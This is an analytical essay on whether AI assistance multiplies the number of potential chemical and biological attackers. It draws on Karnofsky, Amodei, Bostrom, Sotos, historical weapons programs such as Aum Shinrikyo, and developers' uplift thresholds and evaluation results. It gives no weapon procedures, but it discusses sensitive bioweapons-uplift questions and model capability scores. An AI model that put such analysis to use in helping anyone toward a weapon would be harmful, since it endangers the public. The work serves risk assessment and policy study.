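# Does Easier Access to Expertise Multiply the Number of Potential CBRN Attackers? The Evidence for a Tenfold to Hundredfold Increase

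## What the claim says and what it counts

States have built nearly all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Private groups have seldom succeeded, and one common explanation is that the work takes scientific training that few people have. Since ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, AI companies and researchers have warned that AI systems could weaken this obstacle. If almost anyone can get a specialist's answers from an AI system, untrained people might be able to do what only specialists could do before, and the number of potential attackers would multiply. In the larger versions of the claim, the increase is tenfold to hundredfold.

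In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which expected its next models to raise the risk of biological weapons, especially in the hands of people with "little to no scientific expertise". Karnofsky (2024) had already explained the reasoning behind such warnings in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Only a small percentage of the population has the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer people have both the expertise and the desire to do so. An expert might be able to guide a relative novice remotely by answering questions and exchanging pictures and video. If an AI model could do the same, everyone with access to it would in effect have an expert adviser, and many more people could produce and deploy such weapons "if they so choose".

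That last condition matters because Karnofsky's conclusion is about ability, not about how many of the newly able people would choose to act. He also points out that tight control of key materials could limit the danger even if AI gave excellent advice.

The AI system would lower the expertise barrier, which is the knowledge and skill a person needs to make a weapon, as distinct from materials, money and motive. Part of that barrier is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by practice or from colleagues. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using laboratory instruments. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that could be put into words but haven't been recorded. "Communal" tacit knowledge comes from combining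 several fields of expertise. Sandbrink expected AI laboratory assistants to erode the weak and communal kinds but have little effect on the somatic kind, at least until robots do the physical work.

The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, illustrates the distinction. Its lead biological scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but failed in the laboratory. Sandbrink suggests that tailored help with troubleshooting might have changed the outcome, though he adds that the cult also failed for other reasons.

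### Five different numbers

"A hundred times more attackers" could refer to any of five numbers: people who have the knowledge, people who could do the laboratory work, people who could complete the whole operation, people who try in a given year, or attacks that succeed. Two rates link the first three. The laboratory success rate is the share of a group who could complete the scientific work in a working laboratory with no one trying to stop them. The operational success rate is the share of those people who could also overcome real-world obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection.

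An invented example shows how much the five can differ. Suppose that 1,000 people know how to make a certain weapon. Most of them are specialists, so 40 percent could also do the laboratory work, and one in ten of those could complete the whole operation. Each year, one in a thousand of the people with the knowledge attempts an attack, whether or not they have the skill to complete it. Now an AI system gives the same knowledge to another 99,000 people. The newcomers are as willing to attack as the specialists, but they have no practice, and only one in a thousand of them could do the laboratory work.

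| Quantity | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the knowledge | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 times |
| People who could do the laboratory work | 400 | about 500 | 1.25 times |
| People who could complete the whole operation | 40 | about 50 | 1.25 times |
| Attempts per year | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.04 | about 0.05 | 1.25 times |

Knowledge has spread a hundredfold and attempts have increased about as much, but successful attacks have increased only from one every 25 years to one every 20.

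The outcome is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the AI system also coached the newcomers through the practical work until 40 percent of them could do it, every row of the table would rise a hundredfold, and successful attacks would increase from one in a generation to four a year. If these newcomers were also a thousand times less willing to attack than the specialists, a hundred times more people could still complete the operation, but successful attacks would rise by only about a tenth, to 0.044 a year.

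Most of the disagreement over the claim is about those two assumptions: how much of the specialists' ability an AI system can pass on, and how many of the people who receive it would want to use it. The capable pool is the number of people who could make a given weapon if they tried, whether or not they want to. The willingness rate is the share of those people who would try in a given year. The multiplier is the capable pool after the expertise barrier falls, divided by the capable pool before. One estimate of the capable pool may count everyone who could do the science, while another counts only those who could also get the materials and escape notice. In the example, those two counts differ by a factor of ten.

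The example also treats the stages as independent, and they may not be. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat look more achievable, more groups and individuals might attempt it, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Easier access to knowledge could therefore raise the share of people willing to try as well as the number able to. A hundred failed attempts a year would also strain any police force, and some would probably hurt people even if none produced the intended weapon.

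### More people or worse weapons

Warnings about AI and weapons often conflate giving existing capabilities to more people with raising the limit of what the most capable people can do. Sandbrink argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly widen access, while biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm. These tools are trained on biological data to help design proteins and other biological agents, and the actors best placed to use them are already sophisticated.

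Karnofsky similarly distinguishes "basic" from "advanced" weapons. His basic case concerns someone with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep relevant expertise. In his advanced case, moderately resourced state programs use AI to match a well-resourced team of top experts.

The claim about multiplying attackers is about wider access. An AI system that helped only the best laboratories could make the worst possible attack much worse without making any novice capable of one. The multiplier therefore makes sense only for a fixed weapon, where it compares how many people could make that weapon before and after access widens. In practice the two effects may combine, as Sandbrink also warns. A chatbot that operates a design tool for a user would make the worst possible attack worse and also enable more people to carry it out.

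### The developers' thresholds

AI developers make the same distinction in their safety policies, which list capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. They test new models for these capabilities before release.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant levels. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, a model reaches "High" if it can give meaningful assistance to "novice" actors in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known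 weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons during 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

High and CB-1 are therefore the thresholds relevant to the multiplier. Both are based on uplift, the improvement in a person's performance with an AI system over what they achieve with other tools, such as the internet. Karnofsky quotes older company policies that made this comparison explicit. Google's referred to enabling a non-expert "compared to other means", and Anthropic's measured added risk against what search engines and textbooks already provide.

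Neither threshold specifies a number of people. A model could count as giving "meaningful" help if it doubled the number of novices who succeed or multiplied it by a hundred. Calculating a multiplier from uplift also requires the size of the group that receives the help and the share of that group who would succeed with and without it. The size of the group depends heavily on the wording. An earlier OpenAI threshold, also in Karnofsky's paper, gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. Karnofsky's own description requires a college education plus time and money, while the people in the Fortune story need hardly any science. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them.

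These thresholds also cover less than the term CBRN suggests. OpenAI's category is "Biological and Chemical", and Anthropic's CB labels refer to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical threats. A model's status under these thresholds is therefore mostly evidence about biology.

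### Where the newest models stand

In system cards from September and November 2026, both companies place their models above the lower threshold and below the higher one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both High for biological and chemical capabilities. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is "not so confident that they don't". The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes Astra as still highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

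OpenAI's September card for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the kind of evidence behind a High rating. The company hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. It therefore gave the model four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compared its scores with those of human experts. Astra scored about 56 percent on 322 virology questions, against roughly 31 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. It also beat the expert benchmark on a set that scientists had written from their own unpublished procedures. On questions about published procedures, it scored 41 percent, below the expert benchmark of 54 percent.

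The result on the remaining set, which tests tacit knowledge, is harder to interpret because Astra declined to answer many of the questions. It scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent, the most Astra could have scored if it had answered every question. OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four sets. It added that two of the sets may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

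These are strong results, but they measure how well a model answers questions. Only trials in which people do the laboratory work can directly test what a novice could do with the answers. OpenAI therefore calls the High rating a precaution. It took the same position in July 2025 with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Other companies were also being cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that several leading developers had added safeguards against the misuse of CBRN knowledge as a precaution.

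Anthropic words its judgment more firmly. In its September 2026 card, it states that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2.

A model's users may get less help than its rating suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The number of people who gain expertise from a model with CB-1 capabilities therefore depends partly on how well its safeguards work, and a multiplier that assumes no safeguards does not describe most users' situation.

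## The view that more capable people means proportionally more danger

A larger pool of capable people is dangerous only if some of them attack. The simplest assumption is that a fixed share of them will attack in any year, so ten times as many capable people means ten times as many attacks. Some of the best-known warnings about AI and biological weapons rest on this assumption, though it is rarely made explicit.

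*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to create one. It says that only a handful of top scientists could synthesize a new virus a few decades ago, and cites an estimate that 30,000 people now have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It adds that AI assistants could give the skills to "orders of magnitude more people", which would raise the risk by orders of magnitude as well. The claim of a tenfold to hundredfold increase is the same argument with a specific range of one to two orders of magnitude.

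On this view, risk is proportional to the number of people who have both skills and access, but an AI assistant supplies only skills. Hendrycks and colleagues treat access separately, pointing to gene synthesis (the manufacture of custom DNA), whose price they say halves about every 15 months. If access spreads more slowly than skills, the number of people with both will also grow more slowly than the number with skills.

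### Who the newcomers would be

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Carnegie published before the paper on tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) makes the same argument about AI as an expert adviser. He also argues that an expert could make some chemical and biological weapons on a fairly modest budget and without especially scarce materials, though he notes that specialists dispute this for biological weapons.

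Karnofsky reasons that the danger now comes from the few people who both know how to make a CBRN weapon and want to. If AI gave everyone the know-how, the danger would come from everyone who wants to make one. How much larger that group is depends on whether experts are as likely as other people to want such a weapon. Suppose one person in a million wants one, expert or not. A pool of 30,000 experts would then contain 0.03 such people on average, and a pool of 3 million would contain three, a hundredfold increase. The increase would be larger if experts were less inclined to attack than other people, and smaller if they were more inclined.

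Karnofsky was writing about future systems, and in 2024 he thought the best models probably couldn't do this yet. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two "may even be negatively correlated". In his account, someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will raise the loner to a virologist's level of ability. Fortune (2026) notes that he has warned about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons for years.

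Amodei admits there are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefense researcher. Amodei thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual.

He also addresses the more awkward fact that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He argues that when an attack demands great skill, only skilled people can succeed, so successful attackers will be skilled even if skilled people in general seldom want to attack. Crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings, have different perpetrators. He predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, many motivated but less able people would start to act.

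The logic is sound, but it makes the claim hard to check. Researchers can't tell from successful attacks how many less able people would have liked to carry one out, so failed and abandoned plots would be better evidence. Even well-known cases can be read in opposite ways. Amodei lists Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, among the skilled attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same cult as having had "limited expertise" and warns that similar groups could do far worse with help from AI.

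If Amodei is right, the proportional view understates the danger. People who gain the capability would be more willing to attack than the experts who already have it, so a tenfold larger pool would produce more than ten times as many attacks.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that AI models may be useful to attackers in principle without many attackers using them. Biological weapons may not appeal to violent people because they could infect the attacker, don't suit military-style fantasies, and are hard to aim at particular victims. Months of work, even with an AI guide, may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change without warning, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown that they will spend time and effort. He would bet against an attack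 happening immediately after the ability becomes widespread, but he sees a serious risk of one over a few years and across millions of people.

### The arithmetic

The proportional view takes only a line of algebra. Let N be the capable pool and p the willingness rate, so that each capable person attacks in a given year with probability p. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If people decide independently, all N of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one attack is

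1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is small, this is very nearly N × p, so doubling the pool doubles the risk. The table starts from a pool of 100,000 and a willingness rate of one in 10 million. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Capable pool | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
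| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The expected number of attacks rises in proportion to the pool of capable people. The chance of at least one attack can't exceed 100 percent, so it rises more slowly once attacks become likely. A pool a hundred times larger therefore multiplies the yearly chance by about 63. One year with ten times as many capable people carries the same risk as ten years with the original number, which is why the same percentages recur in the last two columns.

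Much of the argument's appeal is that the ratio hardly depends on p while attacks are rare. Someone with no idea how likely a capable person is to attack can still say that ten times as many capable people makes an attack about ten times as likely. But the absolute risk does depend on p. If p were one in 10 billion, a hundredfold increase in the pool would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent.

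The formula gives the expected number of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is N × p × s, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it grows in proportion to the pool only if p and s stay the same. Karnofsky's threshold suggests that s would fall. He is concerned about AI advice that would give a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. If existing experts would succeed half the time, and newcomers who outnumber them nine to one would succeed one time in ten, a tenfold larger pool would produce only 2.8 times as many successful attacks, assuming both groups are equally willing to attack.

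Danger also depends on how much harm each attack does. Insurers model the number of events and the size of each loss separately, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI. They take Karnofsky's scenario as an example and ask how anyone would estimate its probability and its losses in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the question of size in their 2023 overview, because they claim proportionality only for pandemics that kill millions.

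### Versions from before AI assistants

Amodei takes this idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in 2000. Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put comparable destruction "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". The astronomer Martin Rees brought a similar warning to a wide readership in *Our Final Century* (2003).

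*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) turns the idea into a general model. Sotos, a physician, was trying to explain why a galaxy full of planets shows no sign of other civilizations. He suggests that civilizations may destroy themselves soon after they learn to engineer living things. In his model, E is the number of "entities" (people, groups or states) that control some means of ending civilization, and P is the yearly probability that any one of them uses it. The chance that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which is the formula above restated for survival and extended over time. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, so ten times as many entities cut it to a tenth.

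Sotos's E counts only entities that have everything they need, including a way to deliver the weapon, rather than everyone with the skill. He therefore put E at about 2 for the Earth of his day, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known. His P covers accidents and folly as well as malice.

To gauge how far E could rise, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies his model to the smaller figure. If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. To answer the objection that such a project also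 takes a lot of money, the paper repeats the calculation with 2,755 entities and gets 251 years.

These alarming results depend entirely on the inputs. If the yearly chance is one in a billion instead of one in a million, 3.8 years becomes about 3,850, and Sotos has no data on which chance is closer to the truth. The count of authors is also a very high estimate of E. It would apply only if someone discovered a civilization-ending technique that any experienced author could use, and Sotos grants that far fewer people were engineering organisms. His model is a better guide to how risk grows with the number of entities than to how large the risk is.

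Two philosophers then brought the argument into the debate about catastrophic risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. He thinks that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He reasons that a randomly selected person has a small chance of wanting such destruction, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity, so a large enough group will almost certainly include people who do. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

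Bostrom adds that the number of potential attackers matters little unless the weapon is powerful. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions. He considers it an open question whether any such technology remains to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson, who responded to the idea before its formal publication in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was more skeptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for individuals.

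In the 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord agrees that the rarity of terrible attacks is some evidence that few people want to commit them. But the record covers only the small number of people who had the ability. Ord argues that it would be a very poor guide if a hundred times as many people gained that ability.

A rough calculation supports him. If a kind of attack has been possible for 50 years and has never happened, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its average rate is no higher than about one every 17 years. If the pool of capable people then grew a hundredfold and willingness stayed the same, those 50 years without an attack would be compatible with anything from no attacks to six a year.

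Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, disputes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. He objects that Ord makes claims without enough argument to support them. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that the chance of someone having "malign intent" grows as more people gain access to a technique, and he asks what will happen when those people include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and that Ord never shows that biotechnology will give such groups the power he fears. This criticism leaves open whether smaller attacks would become more common.

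### What has to hold

A tenfold larger pool of potential attackers brings ten times as many attacks only if AI gives the newcomers the ability, the newcomers are as willing to attack as the existing experts, people decide independently, and defenses stay the same. Proponents argue for some of these conditions and assume others.

Amodei argues at length that AI confers the ability. Skeptics said in 2023 that Google already provided everything a chatbot could. He answers that Google never provided certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. Skeptics then said that chatbots offered theory but no help with the whole process. He responds by citing Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that AI might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That effect is large but well short of tenfold, and it describes how likely people are to succeed,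 not how many people could make a weapon.

Karnofsky treats the same condition as a hypothesis. He writes that in the ideal experiment, talented people without relevant expertise would be asked to produce a weapon with the help of an AI model, and would be compared with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the hardest steps.

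The assumption that everyone in the pool is equally willing to attack gets much less attention. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no argument for it in the 2023 overview, although their claim of proportionality depends on it. Sotos acknowledges that it is a simplification and explains how to drop it by dividing the pool into groups, giving each its own rate and adding up the results. If 900,000 newcomers join the 100,000 experts in the table, expected attacks not quite double when the newcomers are a tenth as willing as the experts, but rise to 91 times the original number when they are ten times as willing.

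Amodei's contrast between the loner and the virologist is a reason to expect the higher rate. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, similarly suggests that years of training may screen out unstable people before they gain access to dangerous technology. Both accounts of how people become experts are plausible, but neither Amodei nor Wiblin gives a measured rate for either group. Bostrom's conclusion holds even if newcomers have a lower rate than experts, as long as their rate is above zero and the pool is very large.

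Sotos also assumes independence, but Bostrom and Amodei describe behavior that violates it. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would make the idea familiar everywhere and encourage others. Amodei observes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Such copying wouldn't affect the chance of a first attack, which is all the formula covers, but it could lead to more attacks after it.

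Uncertainty about human motives in general has the opposite effect. Suppose nobody knows whether this kind of attack appeals to anyone, so p is equally likely to be zero or two in 10 million. The average is still one in 10 million, but with a pool of 10 million people, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 43 percent instead of 63 percent, and enlarging the pool can never raise it above 50 percent.

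Proponents mostly argue that attackers have the advantage over defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of COVID-19's omicron variant, which infected one in four people in the United States and one in two in Europe within 100 days of its detection. In their 2025 paper, they also argue that cures take far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Sotos adds that someone has to manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and that governments have to decide in time to use it.

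All of this concerns what happens after a release, so it does not show that prevention would stay the same as the number of capable people grew. Karnofsky says that tighter control of materials could stop even a well-advised attacker. Bostrom avoids the problem by limiting his hypothesis to conditions in which states have little capacity to stop individuals in advance.

Prevention has already increased in response to growing ability. In mid-2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, when its tests showed that its models were nearing the point of concern. Amodei reports that these classifiers account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He wrote in January 2026 that nothing required companies to keep such safeguards, so he worries that competition will tempt them to drop the classifiers to save money.

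## The view that expertise is more than information, so the capable pool grows little

The proportional view depends on AI giving newcomers the ability to make a weapon. Some scholars of past weapons programs doubt that AI can do this, because they think information was never the scarce part of expertise. Scientists have published many of the relevant procedures for decades. In these scholars' view, the failed programs lacked practiced staff who had worked together for years in an organization that let them learn. If they are right, an AI system that supplies more information would add few people to the capable pool.

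Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), a nonproliferation scholar at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that collecting the information and expertise for a biological weapon does not guarantee success. She and a colleague had interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians, and managers. In 2014 she expanded the article into a book of the same name.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts misjudged biological weapons by borrowing their ideas from nuclear weapons (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea). The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is the material, which takes rare and expensive technology to produce. Analysts looked for the same obstacle in biology and didn't find it, because most biological materials and equipment have ordinary civilian uses. They concluded that biological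 weapons must be easy to make.

In her account, the difficulty is in using the materials, because living organisms react to small differences in their surroundings and in how people handle them. Staff learn to cope by trial and error, and much of what they learn is tacit. The tacit knowledge a team shares is lost when the team breaks up, and an individual's knowledge fades without practice.

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with its author's reply, highlights two examples. A large team spent ten years preparing a controversial influenza experiment and four years carrying it out, then described it in an eight-page article. In the early 2000s, the US government had trouble reproducing a foam it had once made for Trident missile warheads, partly because specialists had retired.

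### What held the state programs back

The book compares five programs, and most of them had little to show for their time and money.

| Program | Duration and spending | Result, in the book's account |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Several weapons based on known agents; work on engineered agents stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal |
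| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence that documents are not enough comes from Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recounts that the plant received samples and extensive written procedures from the Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but the staff couldn't produce it until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the new site took three more years. The whole effort lasted five years, and the product differed from the original. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, another case study of a Soviet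 plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a militarily useful weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

Stepnogorsk counts against the idea that AI advice can replace experience. The visitors had designed the weapon and could watch the work as it happened, so they were better advisers than any chatbot could be through a screen. A perfect AI adviser in their place might have shortened the three years of adaptation, but nothing in the case suggests that it would have eliminated them.

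Established scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. When the Soviet Union founded the Vector institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that they took about five years to learn the new skills, even though weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The American program had no such teachers at first, and its veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

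Poor organization slowed the learning, in varied ways that better documents would not have fixed. Soviet authorities kept sites apart for secrecy, so discoveries at one didn't reach the others, and staff falsified results because they feared punishment. Iraq preferred party loyalists to competent scientists. The American program was repeatedly reorganized and had low priority. South African scientists faced almost no political interference, but their director used this freedom to enrich himself.

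Secrecy would burden private attackers too, because hiding from the police makes it harder to recruit specialists, stay in one place or ask colleagues for help. An AI adviser might ease the last problem by answering questions without bringing another person into the plot.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also found that weapons scientists themselves could underestimate the difficulty. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. He eventually conceded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

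This evidence shows how long weapons programs took and how well they did. It can't easily be converted into a number of capable people, and any estimate would depend on what counts as a weapon. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, complains that the book has no clear standard for success. He says the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. Yet in the book's account, the Soviet Union was still years away from large-scale tests of an anthrax weapon.

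Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent is not yet a weapon. In a footnote, she had defined success as a weapon that causes mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, she counts the Soviet and American programs as successes, even though their armies were dissatisfied, and the other three as failures.

Hymans's objection still matters for the multiplier. An army wants a weapon it can aim, with prompt and predictable effects, that spares its own troops. A terrorist may need none of this, so some of the obstacles that frustrated generals wouldn't stop a cruder attack. The pool of people who could make a military weapon may be much smaller than the pool who could kill many people. But Hymans does not think the second pool is large, and he calls the lone terrorist who makes a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

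### Aum Shinrikyo's biological program

Aum Shinrikyo's program was the only one of the five run by a private group, so it bears most directly on the claim. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) observed that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation, but never made a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties. He inferred that mass-casualty biological attacks are much harder to carry out than many had alleged.

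The cult was worth an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay based on interviews with biosecurity professionals. Its members once sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera describes errors at several stages. She thinks each step might have looked correct on paper, but that the cult's specialists had no experience of these particular tasks and didn't recognize what had gone wrong.

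Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on how the cult was run. Its leaders interfered in the science and punished failure, so staff invented results. When the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, it lost some of the practical knowledge it had built up. She classes its staff as novices, meaning people with a general education in the subject but no practical expertise. That is hard to reconcile with the lead biologist's doctorate in virology, unless even a doctorate gives little preparation for this kind of work.

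*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key insiders, is the fullest account of the cult's program. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This fits the cult's record, since it did manage to make sarin, a chemical weapon.

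AI could have helped the cult notice its scientific errors, as Sandbrink suggests, but it could hardly have changed leaders who punished bad news. Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A group that keeps trying for years has time to benefit from better advice, but also to acquire skills by practice.

The case is weak evidence on its own. Bleek counts only one other known attempt by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons in this form, the anthrax letters of 2001. One commenter on Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, called the cult's record "freakish incompetence" and doubted that other groups would repeat it.

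### What AI could and couldn't teach

In her article on AI, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who lack a field's basic skills can't tell whether an AI system's advice is right. Even flawless instructions wouldn't give them manual skill or the judgment to adapt a procedure to local conditions. Experts could make better use of the advice, but they would still have to test it in the laboratory.

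The argument about errors in AI advice is weaker than it was, because AI systems now make fewer of them, as GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished procedures suggest. These systems can also provide some of the knowledge that once had to come from a helpful colleague. The argument about manual skill and local conditions does not depend on how accurate the advice is.

Before chatbots, Revill and Jefferson complained in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014) that debates about bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, but they also argued that information and communications technology had eroded some aspects of it. A video, for example, can show a movement that a written procedure can only describe.

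The word "tacit" can also make a barrier sound higher than it is. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual. Most owners soon manage to bake bread. Showing that a task involves tacit knowledge therefore doesn't establish how long beginners would take to acquire it, or how many would give up.

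The practitioners Olvera interviewed think learning practical biology takes years. They compare it to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone more experienced. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even a routine task like transferring small amounts of liquid, and a novice in an improvised laboratory might fail for weeks without finding out why. A commenter who had worked with DNA thought this was exaggerated, and said that ordinary coordination and first-year university training are enough for most such tasks.

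Practitioners know the work better than most AI researchers do, but they learned it in the usual way and have seldom seen anyone try to learn it with an AI system.

Olvera's interviewees do not expect the barrier to last either. Companies already run automated laboratories, though experts have to calibrate each one for a particular task. Even the most skeptical interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make these skills transferable. Olvera adds that no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps if governments regulated these laboratories properly.

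### The case that the barrier is overstated

Most of the historical evidence is old, because the Soviet program ended in the early 1990s and Aum's in the mid-1990s. Since then, biologists have automated much of DNA construction and found far easier ways to edit genes. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked in 2016 whether the book's claims would still hold for the newest of these methods, which the book doesn't discuss. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, noted that the Soviet program was so badly run that its failures are a poor test of what genetic engineering can do.

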